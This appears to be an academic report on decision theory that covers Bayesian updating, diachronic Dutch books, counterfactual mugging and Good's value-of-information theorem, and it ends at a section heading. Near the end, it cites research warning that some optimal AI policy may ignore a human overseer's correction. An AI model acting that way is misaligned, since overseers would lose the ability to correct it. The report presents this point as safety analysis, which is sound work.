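# Updating, Policies and Exploitable Losses over Time in Artificial Agents

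## Beliefs, policies and losses over time

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what will happen. In its standard Bayesian form, the agent has a degree of belief in each relevant claim and a value for each outcome. It takes the action with the highest expected value, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This is enough for a single choice, but most agents choose repeatedly and learn things in between. They need a rule for changing their beliefs. They also need to know whether to choose each action using their beliefs at the time or to settle on one plan for all their actions beforehand. Philosophers and economists have long argued over both questions, which apply equally to artificial agents that take in data between decisions.

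A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. P(H) is an agent's credence in a claim H. P(H | E) is its conditional credence, meaning its credence in H on the supposition that E is true. It equals P(H and E) divided by P(E). *Conditionalization* is the rule that an agent who learns E, and nothing else, should replace each old credence P(H) with the old conditional credence P(H | E). Suppose a merchant wonders whether a ship will dock by Friday (Y) and will hear tomorrow whether the weather is fair (E). The merchant thinks fair and foul weather are equally likely, and has a conditional credence in Y of 0.70 given fair weather and 0.30 given foul. Today's credence in Y must be 0.50, the average of the two. If the merchant conditionalizes, tomorrow's credence will be 0.70 if the weather is fair and 0.30 if it is foul.

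Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, points out that the rule can apply to what an agent actually does with its evidence, to the plan it endorses, or to what it is disposed to do. Arguments from betting losses bear mainly on plans and dispositions, because they depend on how the agent would have responded to evidence it did not receive.

A *policy* assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every observation the agent might make. For example, a merchant's policy might be to sell the cargo early if the weather is bad and wait if it is good. The merchant can judge this policy *ex ante*, using their beliefs before learning the weather (their *prior*), or *ex post*, using their beliefs afterwards. An agent is *dynamically consistent* if, after any observation, it prefers the action that its best policy, judged ex ante, assigned to that observation.

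### The diachronic Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together lose it money whatever happens. In the simplest kind, the agent makes all the bets at once. For example, an agent that pays 0.60 for a contract worth 1 if Y is true, and 0.50 for a contract worth 1 if Y is false, spends 1.10 and gets back exactly 1. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that an agent avoids all such books if and only if its credences obey the axioms of probability. Researchers now use this theorem to test AI systems. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked language models for the probabilities of events in stock-return data, then computed the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. They found substantial incoherence, which irrelevant details could increase by an order of magnitude.

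A *diachronic* Dutch book spreads the bets over time. Each is fair by the agent's beliefs at the moment of the offer, and the set still loses whatever happens. Suppose the merchant responds to good news and ignores bad news. A contract that pays 1 if the ship docks by Friday is worth 0.50 to the merchant today. It will be worth 0.70 after fair weather, and still 0.50 after foul. A trader who knows this can deal with the merchant three times, always at the merchant's own prices:

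| Trader's cash | Fair weather | Foul weather |
|---|---|---|
| Today: buys the contract on the ship | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Today: sells a bet that pays 0.20 if the weather is fair | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Tomorrow: pays out on the weather bet | −0.20 | 0 |
| Tomorrow: sells the ship contract back | +0.70 | +0.50 |
| Total | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The merchant loses 0.10 in either weather, whether or not the ship arrives, and made no trade that looked bad at the time. The loss equals the gap between today's price, 0.50, and the average of tomorrow's possible prices, 0.60. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) studies such gaps in machine-learning models and derives the most that a trader can extract this way. If the agent must always hold enough money to cover the bets it has sold, its largest certain loss is a fraction D/(1 + D) of its wealth, where D is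 the largest gap on any contract about the target that pays between 0 and 1. Here D is 0.10, so the trader can take one eleventh of the merchant's wealth.

A merchant who conditionalized would drop the price to 0.30 after foul weather, and the trader would then lose 0.10 on the same three trades. Changing the size of the weather bet does not help the trader, because any gain in one kind of weather brings an equal loss in the other.

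According to the philosopher David Lewis's *Why conditionalize?* (published online in 2010), Lewis worked out the general argument for a course handout in 1972. Paul Teller published it in 1973. Lewis proved that if an agent will learn exactly one member of a partition (a set of claims of which exactly one is true) and updates by any rule other than conditionalization, a trader who knows the rule can make a diachronic Dutch book against the agent. Brian Skyrms later proved the converse, that in the same setting no such book exists against an agent who conditionalizes and whose credences obey the probability axioms.

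If the rule puts the later credence in some claim too high or too low by an amount δ after evidence E, the book in Skyrms (1993), *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, costs the agent δ × P(E) in every case. The merchant's price after foul weather is 0.20 too high, and foul weather has probability 0.5, so the loss is again 0.10. This book also uses bets on combinations such as "fair weather and the ship docks", so it guarantees a loss even for agents whose prices are correct only on average. A merchant who planned to move to 0.30 after fair weather and 0.70 after foul would pass the test of averages and still lose 0.20 for certain. For the converse, Skyrms observes that any payoff a trader can get from a conditionalizing agent over two days is also available from bets on the first day alone, which reduces the two-day problem to the one-time problem that de Finetti had solved.

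Conditionalizing can expose an agent to a sure loss when the propositions it might learn do not form a partition. In *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, Gallow describes an experiment with a hidden object that is equally likely to be a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere. The participant knows that the experimenter will reveal either "it is green" or "it is a sphere", which overlap because a green sphere fits both. Conditionalizing on either raises the participant's credence in "green sphere" from 1/3 to 1/2. A trader can therefore make a certain profit of 1/6 by buying a contract from the participant beforehand that pays 1 if the object is a green sphere, then selling it back afterwards. Some philosophers reply that the agent should conditionalize on the fuller fact that it *learned* "green", which restores a partition. Gallow answers that an agent who can do so was never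 in the overlapping situation, and concludes that the betting argument cannot support conditionalization as a rule for all evidence.

A diachronic Dutch book requires a trader who knows no more than the agent and can still count on not losing, so not every guaranteed loss over time qualifies. Suppose someone pays 0.60 for a contract that pays 1 if a claim is true, then gets bad news, lowers their credence to 0.40 and pays 0.60 for a matching contract on the claim's negation. They have locked in a loss of 0.20, but as Gallow notes, nobody could have planned to profit from it, since the news might have gone the other way. A diachronic Dutch book also requires an agent with a settled rule for updating. Bas van Fraassen argues that the trader has no sure profit against someone who departs from conditionalization without having planned to, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book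 Arguments* endorses this point. The argument therefore tells against adopting a rule that departs from conditionalization, but it does not show that every unplanned change of mind is irrational.

Patrick Maher objected that the merchant could see the trap and refuse to trade. Skyrms replied that the trader can come back tomorrow. If the weather turns foul, the merchant will then pay 0.50 for a contract that is worth 0.30 by today's conditional credence. Today the merchant can foresee that mistake and expects it to cost 0.20 with probability 0.5, so the expected loss from refusing is 0.10, the same as the loss from accepting the book. Deciding now never to bet is not an option in this problem. Refusing does mean that the loss is no longer certain, because a merchant who stays out today might buy the contract tomorrow at 0.50, see the ship come in, and finish 0.50 ahead.

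### Sure loss, dominance and ex ante value

Maher's merchant avoids a sure loss but still follows a bad policy. Discussions of rationality over time often conflate such failings, so this report distinguishes three of them. An agent suffers a *sure loss* if it ends up with less than it started with, whatever happens. It follows a *dominated policy* if another available policy does better in every state of the world. Its policy has *lower ex ante expected value* if another available policy does better on average under the prior. The table compares a chosen policy with the only alternative in four cases, where E and not-E each have probability 0.5.

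| Chosen policy (E / not-E) | Alternative (E / not-E) | Sure loss | Dominated | Lower ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 / −0.10 | 0 / 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| −5 / −5 | −8 / −8 | yes | no | no |
| +5 / +5 | +8 / +8 | no | yes | yes |
| 0 / 0 | −10 / +30 | no | no | yes |

The top row is the Dutch book, with "never trade" as the alternative. The objection to the victim's choices should be that they are dominated, not that they lead to a sure loss. An agent who must pay one of two bills and picks the smaller has a sure loss but has made no mistake, while an agent who takes a certain 5 over a certain 8 has made a mistake but lost nothing. Pettigrew accordingly defines an agent as vulnerable if its beliefs lead it to one pair of choices, before and after the evidence, when another pair would have left it better off in every possible world.

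The bottom row is the contentious one. The agent declines a gamble worth 10 on average. Whether that was a mistake depends on the prior, since an agent that thought E very likely would be right to decline. It also depends on when the choice is judged. Once E is known to have happened, an agent that declined is 10 better off than one that accepted. Neither defence works for a dominated policy, at least when the choice of policy does not affect the probabilities of the states.

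### Newcomb's problem and policy dependence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he is better off not studying. The reasoning fails because studying changes the probability of passing. Textbooks such as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* therefore require the states in a decision table to be independent of the acts.

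Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows that "independent" has two meanings. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. Whatever the prediction was, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. Yet agents who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, and agents who take both usually leave with a thousand. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) computes expected value using the probabilities of outcomes conditional on the act. If the predictor is right 99% of the time for either choice, the expected value is $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so EDT favours taking one box. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) counts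 only what the act would cause. The act cannot change what is in the opaque box, so CDT favours taking both, which yields $1,000 more.

In Newcomb's problem, neither choice produces a sure loss, since the agent never leaves with less money than it had. Taking one box is dominated if the states are the two possible predictions, but neither choice dominates if the states are instead "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". Before the prediction is made, a disposition to take one box has the higher expected value even under causal decision theory, because the predictor will detect it. The encyclopedia therefore describes a compromise on which it is rational to cultivate this disposition, even though the act of taking one box remains irrational.

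*Policy dependence* is broader than Newcomb's problem, in which the agent always faces the boxes. It means that payoffs or events depend on what the agent would do in situations that may not arise. Suppose an insurer is good at judging which customers would inflate a claim after a burglary, and charges those customers 50 more. Burglary has a probability of 0.1, and inflating a claim brings in 200. For a customer who cares only about money, a policy of inflating claims costs 50 for certain and gains 20 on average, a net loss of 30 compared with honesty. But once the customer has paid the premium and the burglary has happened, inflating the claim gains 200. CDT and EDT both recommend inflating it at that point, because the customer already knows the premium and the act is no longer evidence about it. A customer who reasons this way therefore pays the higher premium even in years without a burglary.

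The policy of inflating is not dominated, since it comes out 150 ahead in a year with a burglary. It belongs in the bottom row of the table, where the only fault is lower ex ante value. The betting theorems exclude such cases. Gallow, for example, explicitly assumes that the truth of a claim does not depend on whether the agent bets on it. In problems without policy dependence, updating appears safe by every measure considered here. Under further conditions, a theorem of I. J. Good shows that an agent can expect free evidence to improve its decisions, or at least not to worsen them.

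When payoffs depend on an agent's policy as well as its actions, the agent can conditionalize perfectly, always choose the best action by its updated beliefs, and still follow a policy that is worse than another by its own prior. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor rewards an agent that wins a coin toss only if the agent would have paid after losing. Updating by Bayes' rule protects an agent from a sure loss to a trader, but in problems like these it can lower the agent's ex ante expected value.

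## Counterfactual mugging, Parfit's hitchhiker and what updating agents lose

An *updating agent* picks each action by its expected value under beliefs conditionalized on what it has observed. Philosophers and AI researchers have studied how much such an agent loses through policy dependence, using a few problems simple enough that the loss can be calculated exactly.

### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines Omega, a being that never lies and can work out what anyone would do in any situation. Omega tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. The agent learns about the deal only after the coin has landed tails. Omega will never come back, and paying has no other effects.

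At that point an updating agent refuses. Paying causes nothing good, so CDT is against it. EDT is against it too, because the agent already knows that the coin landed tails and that no $10,000 is coming, whatever its choice may reveal about its character. (An agent that suspects it is a simulation inside Omega's prediction may see things differently, as a later section explains.) Judged before the toss, the comparison comes out the other way:

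| Policy | Heads | Tails | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse after tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the agent had known about the deal beforehand, it could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it ever refused Omega. After tails, it would then lose $100 by paying and $1,000 by refusing, so even an updating agent would pay. In Nesov's version, the agent hears of the game too late to sign such a contract. LessWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a reference entry on the forum that hosts Nesov's post, reports general agreement that an agent should commit to paying if it gets the chance; the dispute is over whether an agent should pay when it had no chance to commit.

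Nesov's problem also stipulates that Omega never returns, which removes any reason to pay for the sake of future dealings. One reader of Nesov's post compared Omega to a neighbour who spends $100 on someone else's behalf, buying one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 draw, and asks for the money back when the ticket loses. Some readers felt that they would owe it. Others pointed out that people go on living next to their neighbours, so repaying is partly an investment in the friendship. An updating agent can accept that reason, and it could likewise pay an Omega that came back regularly with new coins, to improve its chances in the next round.

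Omega does not have to be perfect. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability q, whichever policy the agent has. An agent that would pay then collects the prize after heads with probability q, so its policy is worth 0.5 × 10,000q − 0.5 × 100, or 5,000q − 50. An agent that would refuse collects the prize only when Omega makes a mistake, so its policy is worth 5,000(1 − q). Paying is better if

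5,000q − 50 > 5,000(1 − q), that is, if q > 0.505.

For a prize R and a payment c, the threshold is 1/2 + c/(2R). Here the prize is a hundred times the payment, so the threshold is only slightly better than chance. If Omega's mistakes are not symmetric, paying wins when the share of payers it rewards exceeds the share of refusers it rewards by more than c/R, which is one percentage point in this case. Paying would therefore win with a predictor that rewarded 30% of payers and 28% of refusers, even though the predictor would be wrong about most payers.

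If the coin were biased, paying would still be the better policy so long as heads had a probability above 1/101. The result is more sensitive to the agent's prior over which beings it might meet. A commenter on Nesov's post proposed No-mega, which never asks for anything and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If an agent expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying Omega gains an expected $4,950(1 − p) and forgoes $10,000p, so it is better only if p is below about 0.33. Another commenter replied that an agent facing Omega has excellent evidence that Omega exists and none that No-mega does. This reply is sensible, but it uses evidence that the agent got from Omega's visit. Someone who makes it and still recommends paying has to explain why the agent should update on the visit but not on the result of the coin toss, and that question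 is part of choosing a prior.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit (1984) gives an older example that doesn't involve a coin. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight and the only other driver around is a stranger. He offers the stranger a large reward for a lift, payable when they reach his home. But he cannot lie convincingly, and he is "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Paying the reward once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows that he would not pay. The stranger can see this, so Parfit spends the night in the desert.

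Parfit thinks the hitchhiker cannot simply decide to keep the promise, even though deciding to would get him home, because nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. Being trustworthy would have been better for him than being never self-denying. Parfit denies that this refutes the Self-interest Theory, according to which it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. The theory does not recommend keeping a harmful disposition. It implies that anyone who could become trustworthy ought to do so, even though keeping the promise afterwards would still be irrational.

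Later writers put the traveller's life at stake. In LessWrong's *Parfit’s Hitchhiker* the fare is $100, and in Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* it is $1,000. Both cast the driver as Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading faces. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) make dying in the desert as bad as losing $1,000,000 and have the driver detect lies with 99% accuracy. The traveller has to say whether they will pay the $1,000 on reaching the city. Once there, a CDT agent sees nothing to gain from paying, and an EDT agent treats being $1,000 poorer as bad news. Both agents can foresee in the desert that they won't pay, so neither can honestly promise to.

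| Policy | Driver reads the traveller correctly | Driver misreads the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in the city | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Refuse in the city | −$1,000,000 | $0 |

If the driver is right with probability q about both travellers who would pay and those who would refuse, the paying policy is worth −1,000q − 1,000,000(1 − q) and the refusing policy is worth −1,000,000q. Paying is better if q > 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 0.50025. At 99% accuracy, the two policies are worth −$10,990 and −$990,000. For a life worth L and a fare c, the threshold is L/(2L − c), which rises to two thirds when the fare is half the value of the life and approaches 1 as c approaches L.

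The computer scientist Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem with the same structure in 2006. Both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 in the first. Leaving the $1,000 corresponds to paying the fare, and the full second box corresponds to the ride. CDT and EDT agents would take the contents of both boxes, so they nearly always find the second one empty. An EDT agent would pay to be blindfolded, because it takes only the second box when it cannot see what is inside.

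Yudkowsky and Soares observe that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and they suspect that the desert story's vivid details and moral overtones explain the difference. If they are right, the intuition that one should pay the driver is weak evidence about what is in one's self-interest, because most people think they should keep a promise to someone who saved their life, whether or not they benefit.

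### Who gets the benefit

On arrival in the city, the traveller's situation looks much like that of the agent facing Omega, because paying costs money and brings nothing new. But the two cases differ in how payers and refusers fare. A traveller who is going to pay is alive and $1,000 poorer, while one who is going to refuse is still in the desert 99 times out of 100, so the payer is better off in the actual world. In the mugging, payers and refusers hear tails equally often, and after tails the payer is $100 worse off. It would have been rewarded only if the coin had landed heads, and it knows the coin landed tails.

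Abram Demski, in *Two Types of Updatelessness*, calls problems like the hitchhiker "all-upside" and problems like the mugging "mixed-upside". He notes that in mixed-upside problems the gain goes to possible selves that the agent no longer believes in, and whether there is a gain on average depends entirely on the prior. One commenter objected that the gain goes to a different possible self in both kinds of problem. The commenter argued that the mugging differs because the agent would be in its position whatever it chose, whereas in an all-upside problem a different choice could mean that the agent was never in that position. Demski accepted this and restated the distinction, saying that the choice of policy rules out some possible situations in both kinds of problem, which is a definite improvement in all-upside problems but a gamble in mixed-upside ones.

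Because of this distinction, Parfit's hitchhiker doesn't prove that an agent should pay in counterfactual mugging. Someone could agree to pay the driver on the ground that only those who pay survive, and still refuse to pay Omega without inconsistency.

### A card game with no special predictor

Omega is implausible, and some people refuse to pay because they suspect a trick. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a game that needs only an opponent with good judgement. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high, so he does best by stating his true belief. They play once. Bob cannot see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

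Alice sees that her card is low. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best result she can get. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high. He will then say 1, and she will lose a dollar. If she never shows her card, Bob learns nothing and says 0.5, which costs her 25 cents every time.

| Alice's policy | Low card | High card | Average loss |
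|---|---|---|---|
| Show low cards | $0 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Never show a card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

An updating Alice shows the low card and saves 25 cents. That policy costs her 75 cents more when the card is high, so its average loss is twice that of never showing the card. Demski and Garrabrant call the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging. As the table shows, Alice gives up a small sum by hiding a low card but saves a larger one when the card is high. According to LessWrong's entry, Garrabrant prefers this game because nobody in it is trying to trick Alice. The problem comes from her own wish to keep a secret. The same reasoning can lead an official to answer "no comment" even when there is nothing to hide.

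The game demands more of Bob than the mugging demands of Omega. Suppose that Bob identifies Alice's policy correctly with probability q, whichever policy she follows, and always trusts his reading. If she shows low cards, her average loss is 0.125 + 0.375q, because Bob, when mistaken, underestimates the chance that a hidden card is high. If she never shows, her average loss is 1 − 0.75q, because Bob, when mistaken, takes every hidden card to be high. Never showing is better only if q exceeds 7/9, or about 78%. A close friend might read her that well, but a stranger probably would not, so a real player should often show a low card.

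### Which defect these cases show

Of the three faults distinguished earlier, refusing Omega has only a mild one, a lower ex ante expected value than paying. It doesn't lead to a sure loss, because the refuser loses nothing whichever way the coin lands. The policy isn't dominated either, because when the coin lands tails, it leaves the agent $100 better off than paying would. Showing low cards also has only this fault, since it does 25 cents better than secrecy whenever the card is low.

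Whether refusing to pay is a dominated policy for the hitchhiker depends on how reliable the driver is and how the states are defined. Suppose the states are "the driver is right" and "the driver is wrong". If the driver is fallible, refusing is not dominated, because a refuser sometimes gets a free ride. If the driver is perfect, only the first state remains, and refusing is $999,000 worse in it. Both policies then involve a sure loss, as with the agent that had to pay one of two bills, and the mistake is choosing the bigger one. A defender of refusing could instead take the states to be "the driver stops" and "the driver leaves". Refusing is then $1,000 better in the first and no worse in the second, so it dominates paying, just as taking both boxes dominates taking one in Newcomb's problem. But the traveller's policy affects which of those states comes about, and dominance reasoning went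 wrong for the same reason when the student decided not to study.

In ordinary problems, an agent can maximize the ex ante value of its whole policy by choosing the best action after each observation separately. It cannot do so here, because the payoff after heads depends on what it would do after tails. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) claims that in such problems, whenever an agent that selects whole policies and an agent that conditions on its observations would act differently, the policy selector outperforms the updating agent. This is because the policy selector could always have chosen to behave exactly as the updating agent does, whereas an updating agent cannot always imitate a policy selector. The claim is correct for ex ante value but not in every case, because among agents that have just seen tails, those that refuse to pay are $100 richer. Someone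 who thinks a choice should be judged by the prospects at the time of choosing can accept the mathematics but deny that the policy selector outperforms the updating agent.

### The side bet

Defenders of paying have an argument that refusing is worse than this, and that it can amount to following a dominated policy. Suppose that before the toss, agents can bet on Omega's coin at even odds. An agent that is going to pay Omega puts $5,050 on tails:

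| Payer's cash | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Omega | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Bet of $5,050 on tails | −$5,050 | +$5,050 |
| Total | +$4,950 | +$4,950 |

An agent that refuses Omega and makes no bet ends with nothing after either heads or tails, so its policy is dominated. Placing bets of its own doesn't change this. If the refuser stakes X dollars on heads, it gets X after heads and −X after tails. A payer can stake X − 5,050 on heads (or, if that is negative, the corresponding amount on tails) and finish with 4,950 + X after heads and 4,950 − X after tails, which is again $4,950 more in both cases. No refuser can be ahead of a payer in both cases, because at even odds the payer's results after heads and tails always add up to $9,900 and the refuser's always add up to zero.

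Most of this argument doesn't depend on Omega. If an agent can bet at odds that match its prior, any option with lower ex ante value than an alternative is dominated by that alternative combined with suitable side bets. For example, the agent in the previous section that declined an even chance of −10 or +30 could have accepted it, bet 20 on the bad outcome, and finished 10 ahead whatever happened. The side bet makes the loss from declining more vivid by turning an average gain into a certain one, but the loss exists without it.

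The obvious objection is that nobody offered the agent a bet. It first hears of Omega after the coin has landed, when no one will offer it even odds on tails. It could have bet earlier without knowing about Omega, but then it would have had no reason to stake $5,050. If it had known enough to choose that stake, it could also have signed a contract to pay, and both sides agree that it should have. The objection holds for the problem Nesov described, because the refuser's policy is dominated only in a larger problem that includes the bet. The refuser is also not the victim of a Dutch book, since no trader gains the $4,950 that it fails to win.

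The argument does have force in one case between the two. Suppose the agent knows about the deal before the toss and can bet on the coin, but cannot bind itself to pay. An updating agent foresees that it will refuse after tails, so it has nothing to hedge and the bet is only a fair gamble. Whatever it stakes, an agent that pays after tails could have chosen a bet that left it $4,950 ahead of the updating agent on both outcomes.

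### The symmetric version

Another variant produces a dominated policy with no side bet and no advance notice. LessWrong's entry credits it to Chris Leong and a forum user called Cousin_it, who came up with it independently, and gives its name as the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. It then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after the opposite result. There are four policies:

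| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

The agent after heads and the agent after tails face a prisoner's dilemma. Each saves $100 by refusing, whatever the other would do, yet both do better if both pay than if both refuse. An agent that follows CDT refuses after either result and gets nothing, while one that always pays gets $9,900. These payoffs are the same however the coin is biased, so disputing the prior cannot justify refusing. They do depend on a perfect predictor. If Omega sometimes errs, a refuser occasionally collects $10,000, and the case for paying again rests on average payoffs, with the same accuracy threshold of 0.505.

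Leong later refined the example in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. Omega asks for $1, and does $1,000,000 worth of damage to the agent if it predicted that the agent would have refused after the opposite result. An agent that always refuses is certain to lose $1,000,000, while an agent that always pays loses $1. One reader objected that this Omega is an extortionist and that giving in to threats encourages more of them, a problem that doesn't arise when Omega offers prizes. The example therefore also needs the assumption that nobody will find out and that Omega will never do this again.

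It is less clear that the symmetric version supports paying in the original mugging. An EDT agent can update on the coin and still pay in the symmetric case. Having seen heads, it may treat its own choice as evidence of what it would have done after tails, and therefore of whether it will receive the $10,000. Paying is worthwhile if it raises the probability of the prize by more than one percentage point. Such an agent pays for its own benefit in the world it knows it is in, so this is an all-upside problem for it. It can still refuse to pay Nesov's Omega, because neither choice there is evidence of a prize to come. The symmetric case counts against making each choice without regard to what one would have done had the coin landed the other way.

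An EDT agent can act differently from one that chooses whole policies if Omega instead asks for $100 after heads and $200 after tails. The two decisions are now less alike, so an agent may reasonably doubt that its answer to one request is much evidence about its answer to the other. An EDT agent that sees no link between them refuses both requests and gets nothing, while an agent that always pays gains $9,900 after heads or $9,800 after tails.

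## When updating is the best policy: Good's theorem and its conditions

Most decisions lack the policy dependence of counterfactual mugging and the card game. When a patient's test is negative, the outcome doesn't depend on what the doctor would have prescribed after a positive one. For decisions like this, there is a strong formal case for learning what one can and acting on it, based on a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967.

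Good's three-page note answered a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about betting on a horse called Eclipse. One estimate of the horse's chances is based only on its jockey, and another is based on the jockey and much more. Ayer asked why a bettor should prefer the second if each is correct given its own evidence. Good proved that a bettor who can use the extra evidence for free should expect to do at least as well by using it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces several earlier versions of the idea. Frank Ramsey proved one in a two-page note from the 1920s that he never published. The logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and L. J. Savage proved a form of the theorem in 1954.

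### A test before a treatment

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to have an infection or to be healthy. On a scale from 0 to 100, the outcome for an infected patient is worth 60 with treatment and 20 without. The outcome for a healthy patient is worth 70 with treatment, because of side effects, and 100 without. Treating is worth 65 on average and not treating 60, so a doctor who has to decide now will treat.

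A free test is correct 80% of the time for both infected and healthy patients. A positive result raises the doctor's credence in infection to 0.8, which makes treatment worth 62 and no treatment 36. A negative result lowers it to 0.2, which makes treatment worth 68 and no treatment 84. The doctor will therefore treat only after a positive result. Since the two results are equally likely, testing first is worth the average of 62 and 84, which is 73, or 8 more than treating at once.

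The test will sometimes harm a patient. One patient in ten is infected but tests negative, and ends up 40 worse off than if the doctor had treated everyone. But four in ten are healthy and test negative, and they end up 30 better off. The average gain per patient is 0.4 × 30 − 0.1 × 40 = 8. If the test were right only 55% of the time, the doctor would treat even after a negative result, so testing would make no difference.

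For the general proof, let U(a, s) be the value of action a in state s, and suppose the agent will make exactly one of the possible observations e. Define

g(e, a) = Σₛ P(s and e) × U(a, s).

This is the part of action a's expected value that comes from the cases in which the agent observes e. In the doctor's problem, the parts are:

| Action | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
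| Treat | 31 | 34 | 65 |
| Do not treat | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Best action in each column | 31 | 42 | 73 |

Someone who acts without looking has to take the same row in both columns, so the best they can do is the larger row total. Someone who looks first can choose a row separately in each column. The expected value of looking is Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) × U(a, s). Since P(e) × P(s | e) equals P(s and e), this simplifies to Σₑ maxₐ g(e, a), and Good's theorem is the inequality

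Σₑ maxₐ g(e, a) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ g(e, a).

To prove it, let a* be the best action for an agent that does not look. In every column, the largest entry is at least as large as the entry for a*, so adding up the columns gives the result. The two sides are equal only if one action is best after every observation with positive probability. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the agent that looks to a government that can set different tax rules in each state. By its own measure of total income, the government cannot do worse than it would with one set of rules for everyone, because it picks the best rules for each state.

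Good's proof assumes that the agent becomes certain of something. But a doctor may glance at a patient and become more worried without being able to say what they saw. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows that the theorem still holds if the agent satisfies what he calls condition M, which requires that its present credences, conditional on its later credences taking certain values, equal those values. If the doctor's credence in infection is p, treatment is worth 70 − 10p and no treatment is worth 100 − 80p. On a graph these are two straight lines, and the value of the better option follows the higher line, forming a curve that bends upward where they cross. The average height of two points on such a curve is never less than the curve's height at their midpoint. A doctor whose credence is 0.5, and who expects it to move to 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, can therefore expect 73 instead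 of 65, whatever causes the change.

Condition M also connects Good's theorem to the betting arguments. Skyrms shows that if there are finitely many credences the agent might have tomorrow, condition M is necessary and sufficient to protect the agent from a diachronic Dutch book, in which a trader makes a sure profit. In ordinary problems, an agent that meets the condition can also expect free evidence to do it no harm.

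### From one decision to a whole policy

Good's theorem compares looking with not looking. The same algebra proves something stronger, namely that an updating agent's separate choices add up to the best possible policy. Let π(e) be the action that policy π assigns to observation e. If the payoff depends only on the state and the action taken, the policy's ex ante value is

V(π) = Σₑ Σₛ P(s and e) × U(π(e), s) = Σₑ g(e, π(e)).

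The sum has one term for each observation, and each term depends only on the action planned for that observation. Changing what the doctor would do after a negative result doesn't affect the term for a positive result. Maximizing each term separately therefore maximizes the sum. Since g(e, a) is P(e) times the expected value of action a given e, the action that maximizes a term is the one an updating agent would choose after observing e.

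The doctor's problem has four policies. Treating everyone is worth 65, treating no one 60, treating only after a positive result 73, and treating only after a negative result 52. The doctor can wait for the result and then choose, instead of comparing all four policies in advance. With ten possible results and three treatments, there would be 59,049 policies, but a doctor who waited for the result would need to compare only the three treatments. With several decisions in a row, an agent that remembers everything it has seen and done can use the same reasoning, starting from the last decision and working backwards. An agent that forgets may not be able to, as a later section explains.

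Good's theorem follows from this result, because "do the same thing whatever you see" is one of the available policies. Ahmed and Salow separate two ideas that the theorem combines. They defend Conditionality, the principle that a rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can do so freely. This is close to trivial, since the agent then has a larger set of options that includes all its earlier ones. The agent also doesn't have to learn the answer. A gambler could program a computer to choose a bet according to what metal a coin is made of, and never find out which metal it is. Looking before acting is useful when it leads the agent to follow the best policy in this larger set. The separate terms in the sum guarantee this for an updating agent.

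In *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) define the value of information as the expected utility of the best policy that can use an observation minus that of the best policy that cannot. For AI safety, they point out that if neither a human overseer's correction nor anything that informs the system about it has positive value in this sense, some optimal policy ignores the overseer.

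### The expected-utility argument for conditionalization

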